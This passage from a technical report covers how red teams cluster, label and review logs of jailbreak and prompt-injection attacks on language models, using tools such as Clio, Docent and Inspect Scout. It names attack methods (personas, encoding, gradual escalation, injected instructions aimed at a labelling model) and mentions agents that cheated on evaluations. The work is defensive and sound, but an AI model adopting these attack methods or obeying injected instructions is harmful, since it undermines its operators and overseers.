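HDBSCAN failed, either discarding most of the templates as noise or putting nearly all of them into two clusters. Its high silhouette scores are misleading because they cover only the templates it kept, in a few clusters. The researchers ran it on full-length embeddings, without the usual dimensionality reduction, so it could still do better after UMAP.

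The silhouette is also a weak guide to the best k-means result. It was highest for the encoder with the instruction, which is useful for a team without labels. But Qwen3 with a Gaussian mixture instead of k-means had a silhouette of 0.092 and an AMI of 0.261, while F2LLM without the instruction had nearly the same silhouette, 0.091, and a much higher AMI.

As a baseline, Damianakis and Psounis also grouped the templates by source benchmark, ignoring the text. They repeated the comparison without Agent Security Bench (ASB), which supplies 2,000 of the templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names. The k-means figures are averages over five random seeds.

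| AMI | All templates | Without ASB |
|---|---|---|
| F2LLM, with instruction | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| F2LLM, no instruction | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3, no instruction | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Benchmark name only | 0.40 | 0.32 |

On the full set, the benchmark's name predicted an attack's method better than the clusters from either encoder without an instruction. Clusters made with the instruction beat this baseline both with and without ASB, but their lead over clusters from the same encoder without an instruction shrank from 0.17 to 0.04 when ASB was left out. Most of the gain seems to come from telling apart a handful of wrappers that each occur 400 times. That is useful in a log full of repeated templates, but it is weaker evidence that the instruction would help with attacks people write from scratch.

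The reference labels also have limits. The first author checked them by labelling 300 records without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels agreed on 97.7% of the decisions about whether a record used each broad mechanism, but the clustering scores depend on the complete set of techniques, which was identical for only 56% of the records. The sample included competition attacks that weren't in the clustering experiment, so agreement may be higher among the 4,663 templates. Because only one person labelled the sample, it is also unknown how often two people would agree.

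Damianakis and Psounis argue that the encoders hold the scores down, because two runs of the labelling model gave almost the same labels. But the model could have made the same mistakes in both runs. Such mistakes would probably lower all the scores, though, so they don't easily explain why the instruction helped.

### Merging collections from different sources

The most discouraging result for anyone who combines datasets comes from a two-dimensional map of the embeddings made with the instruction. Damianakis and Psounis divided the map into ten clusters and counted how often two templates shared one:

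| | Same benchmark | Different benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Identical techniques | 97.8% | 0.3% |
| Different techniques | 39.3% | 1.3% |

Pairs chosen at random shared a cluster 15% of the time, which is higher than both numbers in the right-hand column because many random pairs come from the same benchmark. Attacks from different benchmarks almost never shared a cluster, and using the same techniques didn't make them more likely to. Results were similar for the full embeddings with 33 clusters, where 0.2% of pairs with identical techniques from different benchmarks shared a cluster, compared with 4.8% of random pairs.

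A few large benchmarks probably have a large effect on these percentages, since big groups contribute far more pairs than small ones. Even so, a red team that merges its own log with a public dataset can expect the clusters to reflect where the attacks came from. A method that occurs in both will look like two families and inflate the number of families counted. A cluster that seems new may contain an old method in another author's style. The same could happen with the output of two automated attackers, or of one attacker before and after retraining.

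As with duplicate groups, a quick check is to compute the share of each cluster that comes from its largest source. If most clusters draw over 90% of their transcripts from one source, and the sources are similar in size, the team should cluster each source separately and have a reviewer match the clusters across sources. Subtracting each source's average embedding before clustering would remove constant differences in style between sources, but it would also remove any real difference in the methods they favour.

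### Steering an encoder towards method

An instruction helps only if the encoder's developers trained it to use one. Luo and Chatziafratis tested this with customer messages, checking whether an encoder placed each message closer to one that expressed the same feeling or to one with the same need. An encoder that ignores the instruction scores 100, and one that always follows it scores 200. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored 100 without an instruction and 190 with one. Encoders trained without instructions followed the instruction only about half the time, no more often than if they had ignored it.

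Qwen3's AMI of 0.261 in the PIAtlas results came from running it without an instruction, so it may underestimate what that family of encoders can do. The experiment is good evidence that one instruction helped one encoder, but not that F2LLM is the better choice. Neither all-MiniLM-L6-v2 nor the generic encoders tested in *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025), including BGE, take instructions. With these encoders, putting an instruction in front of every transcript would only add the same words to each input.

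Luo and Chatziafratis offer a way around this. Their program gives a language model the text followed by a question, and records the model's attention to each word just before the model answers. Many encoders average the vectors of all the words with equal weights, but the program uses the recorded attention as the weights instead. If 10 words in a 200-word attack set up a persona, equal weights give them 5% of the embedding, and the recorded weights could give them far more.

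On the customer messages, this raised the scores of five encoders from 100 to between 125 and 158. For four of the five, the gain on news articles was two to six times larger when the articles named the country than when they only implied it. A few words are usually enough to identify a role-play, but an attacker who escalates gradually may never write a sentence that reveals the method. The technique may therefore work for only some attack families, but the researchers didn't test it on attacks.

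If a team knows the bare request behind each attack, it can try to subtract the subject instead. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, did this with activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. They subtracted the activations for each request alone from those for the same request inside a jailbreak. On two-dimensional plots for four chat models, the differences grouped clearly by type of jailbreak.

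Most of the jailbreaks used the same wording for every request, so repeated text explains part of the grouping. It doesn't explain why the type that adds a different string of gibberish to each request also formed a group. The models are old, and a sentence encoder might behave differently, but subtracting one embedding from another is easy to try.

Training can also separate method from subject. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) treat a prompt as a goal plus a framing. They built pairs of prompts with the same goal but different framings, and pairs with the same framing but different goals. They then trained a small module on these pairs to split a model's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. They use the framing list to detect jailbreaks, but a red team could use it to cluster attacks. They don't try to separate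 the two completely, partly because not every framing makes sense with every goal. The same problem arises in real attacks. If claims of a medical emergency appear mostly with requests for drugs, no encoder can fully separate the method from the subject.

Khodayari and colleagues avoided the problem by using clusters only to identify what the attackers wanted. To identify techniques, they wrote a description of each known technique and used a language model to estimate the probability that a prompt's template matched it. They accepted matches with a probability above 0.7 and reviewed the labels by hand. Unlike most clustering, this method can find several techniques in one prompt, but only techniques they had already described.

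### Choosing the text to embed

The text given to the encoder can also determine whether clusters follow method or subject. Much of the guidance on choosing that text comes from practice and reasoning, not measurement. For example, Damianakis and Psounis masked payloads because templates with the same request might otherwise group together, but their experiment did not establish this.

| Text embedded | Suits | Main weakness |
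|---|---|---|
| First message | Single-message attacks | Misses everything that comes later |
| Attacker's turns only | Grouping attacks whatever the outcome | Still contains the payload |
| Whole transcript | Studying how the model fails | Replies can outweigh the attack |
| Each turn separately | Attacks that change method midway | Loses the order unless the team records it |
| Summary | Long or multilingual transcripts | May leave out the decisive detail |
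| Template alone | Finding reused wrappers | Requires removing the payload |

**Model replies** can distort the clusters because refusals are so alike. Suppose an encoder averages over words, and unrelated passages have orthogonal vectors of equal length. Two unrelated 40-word attacks that receive the same 80-word refusal then have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the same 40-word attack gets that refusal once and an unrelated 80-word answer another time, the two transcripts have a similarity of only 0.2. The clusters would separate transcripts mainly by whether the model refused, not by the attack.

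The effect is weaker with real encoders, and when a long attack is followed by a short refusal. With 400-word attacks, the similarity of the two unrelated transcripts drops from 0.8 to 0.04. Still, leaving out the replies is as sensible here as in duplicate detection, except perhaps for attacks on agents, where the attacker's text can arrive through a tool's output.

Length limits also favour embedding only the attacker's turns. Ten exchanges, each with 100 tokens from the attacker and 300 from the model, make 4,000 tokens. An encoder that stops at 512 tokens processes only the first two of the attacker's messages, or the first five if the team leaves out the model's replies. The encoder in the PIAtlas experiment accepted up to 16,384 tokens, and the researchers cut nothing off.

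**Attacks spread over several turns** are harder to cluster by method, because each message may look harmless and no single turn reveals the method. PIAtlas treats the arrangement of turns as part of how an attack reaches the model, and labels the turns one at a time. A red team can embed and cluster each turn in the same way, then describe a transcript by its sequence of turn clusters, such as "general question, fiction, harmful request". Averaging the turn embeddings would lose this order, so a transcript and its reverse would get the same embedding.

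The team should usually decode **encoded text** before embedding it. Damianakis and Psounis have annotators decode hidden text before labelling it, because they can't otherwise see whether it contains a persona or a false claim of authority. Hossain and colleagues found very low similarity for Base64, which suggests that decoding makes sense for embeddings too. However, encoding is itself an attack method, and decoding removes that clue, so the team should keep the original transcript and record which encoding the attacker used.

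The PIAtlas clusters offer little evidence on this point because only about 5% of the 4,663 templates used obfuscation. The figure was 69% in a labelled sample from the LLMail-Inject competition, where people were attacking a defended system. A red team's log may look more like the competition data.

Masking payloads is the most direct way to reduce the subject's influence on clusters, but it isn't always possible. Only 4,182 of the attack instructions in PICorpus, under 1%, had a separable payload before Damianakis and Psounis ran a special extraction step. Masking can also leave clues to the subject in the text, such as the tool names in ASB's templates, which match its requests one to one.

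**A summary** of each transcript can deal with length, languages and encoding at once. Anthropic's Clio uses summaries this way for ordinary conversations. The team can also ask for a summary that describes the method and omits the request, for the same reason they would give the encoder an instruction.

A sensible starting point for finding attack families is to embed the attacker's turns, decoded and with payloads masked where possible. A team can test this choice on a small set of attacks, such as ten methods each used for ten requests. Every attack then has 9 others with the same method, 9 with the same request and 81 with neither. If the nearest neighbour has the same request for 70 of the 100 attacks and the same method for 20, the embeddings group attacks mainly by subject. The team can repeat the count with masked payloads, with an instruction or with summaries, and keep the version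 in which nearest neighbours most often share a method. It should write each attack from scratch, because reusing one template for all ten requests would only test whether the encoder recognises repeated wording.

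## Can a language model name the clusters, or do the grouping itself?

A clustering algorithm returns numbered groups, and someone has to find out what each one contains. BERTopic's word lists help a little, but a reviewer can't tell from "character, story, scene" whether the attackers wrote fiction or asked the model to play a role. A language model can read some of the transcripts in each group and write a label in plain words. It can also describe every transcript before clustering, or sort the transcripts into groups itself.

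### Writing a label

The first step is to choose which members of a cluster the model will read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper about the system Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models, takes 50 members of each cluster at random. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (Islam, 2026) uses the five texts closest to the cluster's centre.

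For attacks, the random sample is safer than the most central texts. If a tenth of a cluster's members use a different method, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them, while the five most central texts may well include none. If only 1% use a different method, a random sample of 50 includes none of them about 60% of the time.

The model also needs texts from outside the cluster for comparison, so Clio's prompt includes the 50 texts closest to the cluster's centre that belong to other clusters. Without them, a model that reads 50 role-plays asking for phishing emails may name the cluster "Role-play attacks", even if three neighbouring clusters are also full of role-plays.

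Clio then prompts the model for a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. A red team should also ask for a rule stating what belongs in the cluster, what doesn't, and how to decide borderline cases. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind UK AISI's seven-stage guide, similarly recommends defining every category and giving examples that do and don't match it.

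A rule lets the team test the label. They give a second model call the rule and 40 transcripts that weren't in the first call, 20 from the cluster and 20 from its nearest neighbours, in random order. If the model accepts 19 of the members but also 12 of the neighbours, the label is too broad. If it accepts only 8 members and no neighbours, the label fits only part of the cluster. This is a quick first check that doesn't replace a test with human readers.

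### How labels go wrong

Overly broad labels, such as "Harmful requests", are a particular problem with harmful text. When Tamkin and colleagues checked their cluster titles by hand, 99% were accurate for ordinary conversations and 96% for conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The most common fault in the flagged group was a title that described the type of harm too generically. This finding rests on only about three bad titles out of 83, but it is a plausible mistake for a model to make. Contrasting texts help prevent it. If the model still can't find a narrower label, the cluster may be a mixture, and the team should split it and label the parts.

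A label that fits only the central members is harder to notice, because reviewers often see the central examples first. To catch such labels, the team can take half of the test transcripts from the outer edge of the cluster.

Sometimes two clusters get the same name. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that several of Clio's clusters may describe the same behaviour. The algorithm may have split one attack family in two, or the labels may omit a real difference between two families. To find out, the team can show the model transcripts from both clusters together and ask for a rule that separates them. If the rule fails on transcripts the model hasn't read, merging the clusters is reasonable.

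Models may also refuse to describe harmful text. To prevent this, Clio's prompts tell the model not to hesitate over harmful subjects and supply the first words of its answer. Refusals are likely to be most common for the worst attacks, so a program that skips them loses the transcripts the team most needs to see. The program should record each refusal, try another model, and send any transcripts that still lack a description to a person. A model may instead give a vague description, which is a milder failure that counting refusals won't reveal.

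The last failure is specific to attack transcripts, in which the attacker wrote instructions for a language model to follow. The labelling model may follow them too. Even with ordinary evaluation logs, Dubois and colleagues found that a model asked to grade a transcript sometimes continued the transcript's task instead. They recommend telling the model that its job is to grade a transcript and clearly marking where the transcript begins and ends.

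Many attacks are designed to break out of marked boundaries, so a red team can't rely on those alone. The labelling model should have no access to tools, and its answers should come from a fixed list where possible, so that a successful injection produces nothing worse than a wrong label. Giving the model one transcript at a time also helps, because if a prompt contains 50 raw transcripts, any one of them could change the label of the whole cluster. To measure the risk, the team can copy some transcripts, add a harmless instruction to give a particular wrong label, and count how often the model follows it.

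### Clio, step by step

Tamkin and colleagues built Clio to find patterns in Claude conversations without having people read them. It works in five steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers a question about it in at most two sentences, leaving out personal details. The question might be what the user is asking for overall. Clio also records facts such as the language and the number of turns.
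2. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each answer into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. K-means groups the embeddings. The researchers don't publish the number of clusters, because it would help abusers work out how much activity they could hide.
4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labels each cluster from the summaries, using the method described above.
5. The larger model arranges the clusters into a hierarchy.

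The hierarchy is needed because a large collection can produce thousands of clusters, too many for one prompt. Clio embeds their names and descriptions and uses k-means to divide them into neighbourhoods of about 40. The model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates across neighbourhoods, and assigns every cluster to one of the categories that remain. It then renames each category to fit the clusters it received. Clio repeats this for each level, shrinking the number of groups by the same ratio every time:

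ratio = (*n*_top / *n*_base)^(1/(*L* − 1))

Here *n*_base and *n*_top are the numbers of groups at the bottom and the top, and *L* is the number of levels. Three levels that go from 1,000 clusters to 10 have a ratio of (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the middle level has 100 clusters.

The question in the first step determines what the clusters are about. Tamkin and colleagues mention the user's prompting style as an alternative to the topic, which is close to what a red team wants. Summaries also partly protect the labelling model, because an attack reaches it only if the summary reproduces it.

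Clio has found at least one shared template: many accounts in one large cluster had used the same complex prompt structure to get sexual role-play from Claude. Anthropic investigated and removed the accounts. For safety work like this, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes that protect users' privacy in other runs.

### What the 94% measures

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 known topics. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without being given the topics. The model then matched each cluster to one of the 20 topics, which put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

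This doesn't establish how accurate Clio would be on attacks. The topics describe only what a conversation is about, so two attacks that make the same request by different methods would count as correctly grouped. The researchers also had Claude write each conversation around a single topic, whereas a real attack may hide its subject or try to mislead the model that summarises it.

The last step was also easier than in real use, because the model was given the list of correct topics to choose from. When Clio had to generate its own top-level categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

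A second test used 19,488 conversations on 18 harmful or unethical topics, and accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the analysis and the quality of the test conversations. Some of the topics also overlapped. This result is more relevant to a red team than the 94%, but it still measures grouping by subject. Newer models may do better than the Claude 3 family, so a team should run its own test on attacks whose methods it knows.

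### Extracting tactics before grouping

A summary gives each transcript one description, but attacks usually combine several methods. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes an early system that extracted the methods separately. The researchers took 16,854 prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They kept only prompts that came from conversations flagged by a moderation filter and that a lightly safety-trained model answered harmfully.

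They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then separated the plain request in each prompt from the tactics around it. It could use the 35 tactics or propose new ones, and had to give an excerpt and a reason for each tactic and a definition for each new one.

GPT-4 found 105,438 tactics, about six per prompt, many of them repeats. The researchers embedded each tactic's definition and merged tactics whose definitions had a similarity of at least 0.75, which left 5,688 clusters. They compared definitions because tactics with very different names sometimes meant the same thing.

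The 5,688 clusters are not a count of the ways to attack a chatbot. PIAtlas divides prompt injections into just 34 techniques. The cluster counts for the two collections are also a hint that the merging was incomplete. Processed separately, the collections produced 2,526 and 3,903 clusters, or 6,429 in total, only 741 more than the combined figure. If merging worked the same way each time, about 741 clusters occurred in both collections. Users of the two services may have shared few tactics, but it is at least as plausible that the threshold left many rewordings in separate clusters.

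The filter also removed every prompt that failed against one particular model, so the results can't show which tactics fail. The extraction step is still a good idea, because it separates the method from the request before encoding. A red team that copies it should calibrate the threshold on pairs of its own definitions.

### Asking a question of every transcript

Transluce, a research organisation, makes Docent, a tool for examining transcripts of AI agents. In its original search feature, the user described a behaviour in a rubric, a model checked every transcript against it, and Docent clustered the results. Transluce no longer recommends this as the main workflow, but did not give a reason in its notice of the change.

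The replacement is an analysis plan, a script that the user's coding agent writes. Some steps query a database, and others have a model read the results. In an example from Transluce, a query selects 100 transcripts and the model answers a question about each one in a separate call. A second query gathers the 100 answers into a list, and one more model call sorts them into groups.

Sorting is now set by an instruction instead of a fixed feature, so a team can ask for groups by attack method or by the weakness an attack exploits. Transluce suggests splitting each group further until it is specific enough to act on. A later step can then go through the whole collection with the proposed group names as the only permitted answers. The user can require approval before each reading step, and the script records what the model was asked.

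The call that groups the answers is the weak point. At 100 tokens per answer, 4,001 transcripts would produce a prompt of about 400,000 tokens, and Dubois and colleagues warn that models often miss items in the middle of long inputs. It is safer to group the answers from a random sample of a few hundred transcripts, then sort the full collection into the resulting categories, one transcript at a time. If the model does group a long list, the program should check that every item appears in the result, because a model can silently omit some.

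Reviewers also need to trace each group back to the transcripts that support it. Transluce points out that a step can cite only the items placed directly in its prompt. The grouping step can therefore cite the earlier answers but not the transcripts behind them, so a reviewer has to follow the citations through both steps.

### Scanners from UK AISI and CAISI

UK AISI built the open-source tool Inspect Scout with the company Meridian Labs. It runs scanners, which are functions that read part of a transcript and return a structured result, such as a category with an explanation. Some scanners search for fixed strings, while others send a question to a language model. Someone usually defines a scanner's categories in advance, whereas clustering finds the groups first and names them afterwards.

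In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues investigated why a model did worse than expected on cybersecurity tasks. They read some transcripts and found that it sometimes refused. Searching for phrases such as "not able" missed many cases because models worded their refusals differently. They therefore wrote a scanner that had a language model choose between four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 validation samples, it chose the right category 99.0% of the time.

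That is a very good score, but the question is fairly easy because a refusal is usually visible in what the model writes. Attack methods overlap and are harder to define. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner model in one sentence and credits the score to Sonnet 4 in the next. This discrepancy matters because Dubois and colleagues advise validating a scanner again whenever the model changes.

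Several of their safeguards suit attack transcripts. They suggest adding an "other" category for cases that fit none of the definitions, and asking the model for an explanation before it gives a grade. They also require the model to cite the relevant passage, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't there. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool built on Inspect Scout that links each scanner result to the turn it came from, so a reviewer can check it quickly.

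The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, contributed to the seven-step paper and advised on Inspect Scout's features, as it explains in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. It had already built a tool to search past evaluations for agents that cheated, partly because spot checks can miss rare behaviour. Three models review each transcript and each rate their confidence in any suspected problem from 1 to 10, with a justification and the relevant message numbers. In its published example, CAISI reports detections with an average confidence of 5 or more.

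Averaging three models' scores suppresses false alarms from a single model, but it can also suppress a correct detection that the other two missed. Scores of 9, 2 and 2 average 4.3, which is below the cutoff. A red team should also look at any transcript on which one model is very confident and the others disagree. Agreement between all three is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained in similar ways can make the same mistake.

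### Letting a model correct the clusters

A model can also repair clusters made by an algorithm. Islam tested this in April 2026 on X and Bluesky posts about veganism. HDBSCAN made the first clusters. GPT-4o summarised each one from its five most central posts and checked whether those posts supported the summary, and the program dropped clusters that failed. The implementation then merged clusters whose summary embeddings had a similarity above 0.85, although the paper presents merging as a task for the model's reasoning.

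| | Original clusters | After refinement | Silhouette before | Silhouette after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 359 | 232 | 0.122 | 0.674 |
| Bluesky | 37 | 36 | −0.017 | 0.979 |

The silhouette scores are very high, especially for Bluesky, where the refinement removed or merged only one cluster. This is possibly because the program dropped a large, mixed cluster and left mostly copies. Only 1,752 of the 13,032 Bluesky posts were unique, and identical posts form perfectly tight clusters unless someone removes the duplicates first.

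Islam tested whether refining the clusters changed how similar the posts within each one were. On X, the model's refined clusters did not differ significantly from the original ones (*p* = 0.48). Islam reports that refinement with embeddings alone did significantly better than both, although its plotted similarities were lower. On Bluesky, none of the differences were significant.

The evidence is better for using a model to sort individual texts. GPT-4o assigned each post to one of the final labels, and annotators accepted its choice for 78% of the sampled posts on X and 90% on Bluesky, compared with 39% and 42% for BERTopic. Broad labels contributed to the errors on X. The 232 clusters there ended up with only 14 labels, and one of these, which covered the "impacts, challenges, and discussions" of veganism, overlapped with several others, so GPT-4o gave it posts that belonged elsewhere.

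For a red team, the coherence check has a serious gap. The model checks the summary against the same five posts the summary was written from, so a cluster with a uniform centre and mixed edges will pass. Checking against randomly chosen members would be much stricter. Dropping the clusters that fail is also risky with attacks, so it is better to send them to a reviewer.

### Cost, repeatability and unexpected findings

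These designs differ most in how much text the models process. Suppose the 4,001 transcripts left in the invented collection average 2,000 tokens each and form 40 clusters, and each summary or answer is 100 tokens long.

| Design | Tokens read | What repeats exactly | Can it find a method nobody has named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster, then label from 20 transcripts per cluster | 1.6 million | The clusters, with a fixed seed | Yes, if the method forms a cluster |
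| Summarise, cluster and label, as in Clio | 8.4 million | The clusters, if the team saves the summaries | Yes, if the summaries mention it and it forms a cluster |
| Answer an open question, then group the answers, as in Docent | 8.4 million | Only saved results | Yes, if the question is broad enough |
| Sort into fixed categories with three models | 24 million | Only saved results | Only through "other" |

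At $3 per million tokens, the price of the larger model in Clio's 2024 estimate, reading would cost about $5 for the first design, $25 for each of the next two and $72 for the last. A person who read one transcript a minute would need 67 hours. These costs are too low to justify choosing a weaker design. Cost matters more for agent transcripts, which can be far longer. At 100,000 tokens each, a single pass would cost about $1,200, and a pass by each of three models would cost $3,600.

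Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio can process 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each for $48.81, of which $45 pays for the summaries. Their figure for labelling seems too low, because it is based on 1,000 tokens of input per cluster, but 100 summaries of 100 tokens each come to 10,000 tokens. Correcting this raises the total to about $76, which is still less than a tenth of a cent per conversation.

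Repeatability is a bigger weakness. Dubois and colleagues list variation between runs as an open question. Clio names its clusters at a temperature of 1, so the wording can change from run to run. Docent reuses stored results when nothing in a step has changed, which makes an analysis reproducible but doesn't show whether a fresh run would give the same results.

Changing the model can also change the results. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes an Inspect Scout scanner that checks whether a model's reasoning matches its answer. The researchers tried three models as the judge and found that the choice mattered, so they used one model for every measurement. That keeps comparisons consistent, but the judge may still make the same errors each time. A red team can sort the same 200 transcripts twice with one model and once with another, and count how many change category. If many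 do, the category definitions probably need work before the team compares counts from two attack campaigns.

Each of these designs makes assumptions about what to look for. A summary of the user's request may leave out the attack method. Fixed categories are the most restrictive, since a model may force a strange attack into the nearest category instead of choosing "other". Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

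For a red team, the most useful approach is probably to start with open-ended descriptions and finish with fixed categories. A model first reads a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts, plus those that HDBSCAN left as noise, and describes how the attacker in each one tries to get compliance. Human reviewers turn the descriptions into categories with written rules, and the model then assigns each transcript in the whole collection every category that applies. The reviewers read everything marked "other" and add any new method they find as a category for the next run.

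## How are rare but serious attacks kept in view?

Ten of the 10,000 transcripts in the invented collection record a rare attack that succeeds every time. A reviewer who reads 200 transcripts at random has a 98% chance of missing any particular one, so the chance of missing all ten is about 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. The reviewer would have to read about 2,600 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

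Removing near-duplicates makes a random sample more likely to include the rare attack. Even so, a random sample of 200 from the 4,001 transcripts left after MinHash has a 60% chance of missing all ten transcripts of that attack. Each step that shrinks the collection can also remove the rare attack.

### Where the ten transcripts can disappear

A rare attack may put a dangerous new payload into a familiar template. A near-duplicate filter may then merge it with a harmless variant, because a short payload hardly changes the similarity. If the transcript chosen to represent the group contains a trivial request, anyone who reads only the representatives will miss the attack.

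If rare attacks survive deduplication, k-means puts them in the nearest cluster, where they may be ten transcripts among hundreds. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 15 can't give a group that small its own cluster, so it either attaches them to a larger one or marks them as noise, which many teams never read. Clio also hides small clusters in its ordinary runs to protect users' privacy, and Islam's program dropped clusters that failed a coherence check.

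A severe attack can go unnoticed even if it hasn't been deleted. A reviewer who opens a cluster usually sees its most central members first, and if ten severe attacks share a cluster with 100 mild ones, those central members may all be mild. If the mild attacks score 1 on a severity scale from 1 to 5 and the severe ones score 5, the cluster has a mean of 1.4 and a median of 1, and only the maximum shows that it contains severe attacks.

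### Grading severity before removing duplicates

The most direct protection is to grade every transcript for severity before merging any. A language model can grade both how much harm the request would do if fulfilled and how far the target model complied. The program then does not merge transcripts whose grades differ by more than one level. At the prices in the previous section, grading all 10,000 transcripts costs about $60, compared with $24 for the 4,001 left after MinHash.

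The grades will contain errors. If the grader wrongly calls 1% of harmless transcripts severe, it raises about 100 false alarms, which take less than two hours to read. Missed attacks are the bigger worry, and they are why a team can't rely on the grades alone. A grader is most likely to underrate an attack that its instructions don't describe, and a rare attack may well be one of those.

For each duplicate group, the program should list every member and record the highest severity grade, as well as count the transcripts and successes. This takes almost no storage, and it lets a reviewer undo a bad merge. Fuzzing tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs until it crashes. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, describes fuzzing tools that compute two fingerprints for each crash. The coarse one uses only the names of the functions that were running,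 while the fine one adds line numbers and covers more functions. A red team could likewise assign every transcript to both a loose and a strict duplicate group, then read the transcripts by loose group and check the strict groups inside each one.

The most severe member of a group is usually a better representative than the most central one, but it misrepresents what the group is like, so it is best to show both. The member rated most severe may also be a grading error, especially in a large group. If a grader wrongly rates 1% of harmless transcripts as severe, and its errors are independent, a group of 100 harmless transcripts has a 63% chance of containing at least one rated severe, and a group of 6,000 is practically certain to. Having a second model regrade the top few members can catch these errors and takes little compute.

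### Reading from every cluster and from the noise

A reviewer with time for 200 transcripts could read five from each of 40 clusters. If the rare attack has its own cluster, the reviewer is certain to see it. If its ten transcripts are in a cluster with 100 others, five random picks include at least one of them only 38% of the time, slightly worse than the 40% chance from reading 200 transcripts picked at random from all 4,001. Sampling from every cluster therefore does little for an attack grouped into a larger cluster. It also over-represents small clusters, so any success rate computed from the sample needs reweighting by cluster size.

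Reading some of the noise points is worthwhile because small attack families often end up among them. If HDBSCAN marks 800 of the 4,001 transcripts as noise, including all ten rare ones, a reviewer who reads 200 of the 800 at random has a 94% chance of finding at least one rare transcript. At 70% noise, one of the rates in the PIAtlas experiment, there would be about 2,800 noise points and the chance would fall to 52%.

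The team can also cluster the noise points again, with a minimum cluster size of 5 and a low value for minimum samples, so that ten similar transcripts can form a group. This produces many tiny clusters, some of which exist only by chance, but reading one transcript from each of 60 clusters takes an hour.

If the log records outcomes reliably, a simpler option is to read every successful attack outside the big template, plus one successful copy of the template. In the invented collection, that is 410 transcripts, which one person could read in about seven hours. A random sample is a poor substitute when there is time to read every success. Larger collections will have too many successes for this, and reading only the successes would still miss attacks that the log wrongly marks as failures.

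### Outlier scores

A team can rank transcripts by how far they lie from the rest instead of reading noise points in random order. The simplest score is the distance to the *k*th-nearest neighbour, which HDBSCAN calls the core distance. In the earlier example with points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, if *k* = 2, the point at 10 scores 8 and the others score 1 or 2.

This score judges every transcript by one standard, so a varied family whose members are all far apart can fill the top of the list. HDBSCAN's own outlier score, GLOSH, instead compares each point with the densest part of its own region. *Exploring the Feasibility of Employing a Hybrid Machine Learning Method* (2025), a study of students' physics essays, gives the formula as

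GLOSH = 1 − ε_max/ε

Here ε is the point's core distance and ε_max is the core distance at the densest point in its cluster. In the example, ε_max is 1, so the point at 10 scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, the points at 0 and 3 score 0.5, and those at 1 and 2 score 0. A varied family that forms its own cluster now gets low scores.

GLOSH can give an ordinary transcript a high outlier score when its cluster contains near-duplicates. If near-copies of a template have core distances of 0.01, an ordinary transcript in the same cluster with a core distance of 0.2 scores 0.95. It makes sense to remove near-duplicates before computing the score, as long as severity grades have already been assigned.

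Both scores can miss a rare attack that appears several times. If it appears in ten transcripts that are each other's nearest neighbours, their scores may be low with *k* = 5. With *k* = 10, each transcript's tenth neighbour has to come from outside the group. Ghosh, Naldi and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Parameter-free Outlier Detection using HDBSCAN\* Outlier Profiles*, measured this effect by adding artificial outliers to real datasets. They took as many top-scoring points as there were outliers and calculated the share that were outliers. On a medical dataset called PIMA, the share for outliers in tight clumps was 0% with a neighbour setting of 5, 4% at 10 and 100% at 25. For scattered outliers close to ordinary points, it peaked at 86% with a setting of 10 and fell to 59% at 100.

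No single setting suits both. Ghosh and colleagues compute the scores for every setting from 2 to 100 and choose the one where the sorted scores stop changing much. This worked well on their artificial outliers. A red team could also run two or three settings and review the top of each list, which means more reading.

### Why an outlier is often only garbled text

An outlier score measures how unusual a text is, not how dangerous the attack is. Truncated logs, encoding errors and pages of tool output resemble nothing else in the collection, so an encoder may place them far from everything. A serious attack may score low because it consists of ordinary sentences in a popular template, with one dangerous noun.

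The evidence on real text is discouraging. Ghosh and colleagues also tested five methods on a collection of newsgroup posts in which one class was rare. Even with the best settings, only 13% of the top-scoring posts under GLOSH or neighbour distance belonged to the rare class, and the best method reached 20%. Changing the method may not solve the problem, since *TAD-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for finding anomalous texts with embeddings, cites earlier work in which no single model did best on every dataset.

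Pelleg and Moore (2004), in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, describe the same difficulty in astronomy. In their example, current theories explain 99.9% of the objects in a sky survey. Of the rest, 99% are uninteresting anomalies, such as sensor faults or satellite trails. A survey of a million objects would have 1,000 anomalies, and only ten would be worth an astronomer's time.

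Their remedy is to have the expert name the boring types as they turn up, so the program can stop showing them. Red-team reviewers could do this with labels such as "cut-off log" and "tool error". A label like "gibberish" is riskier, because some attacks append random-looking strings or encode the request. Checking whether the model complied with a garbled message is safer than discarding it for its appearance.

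### Rare groups that are not outliers

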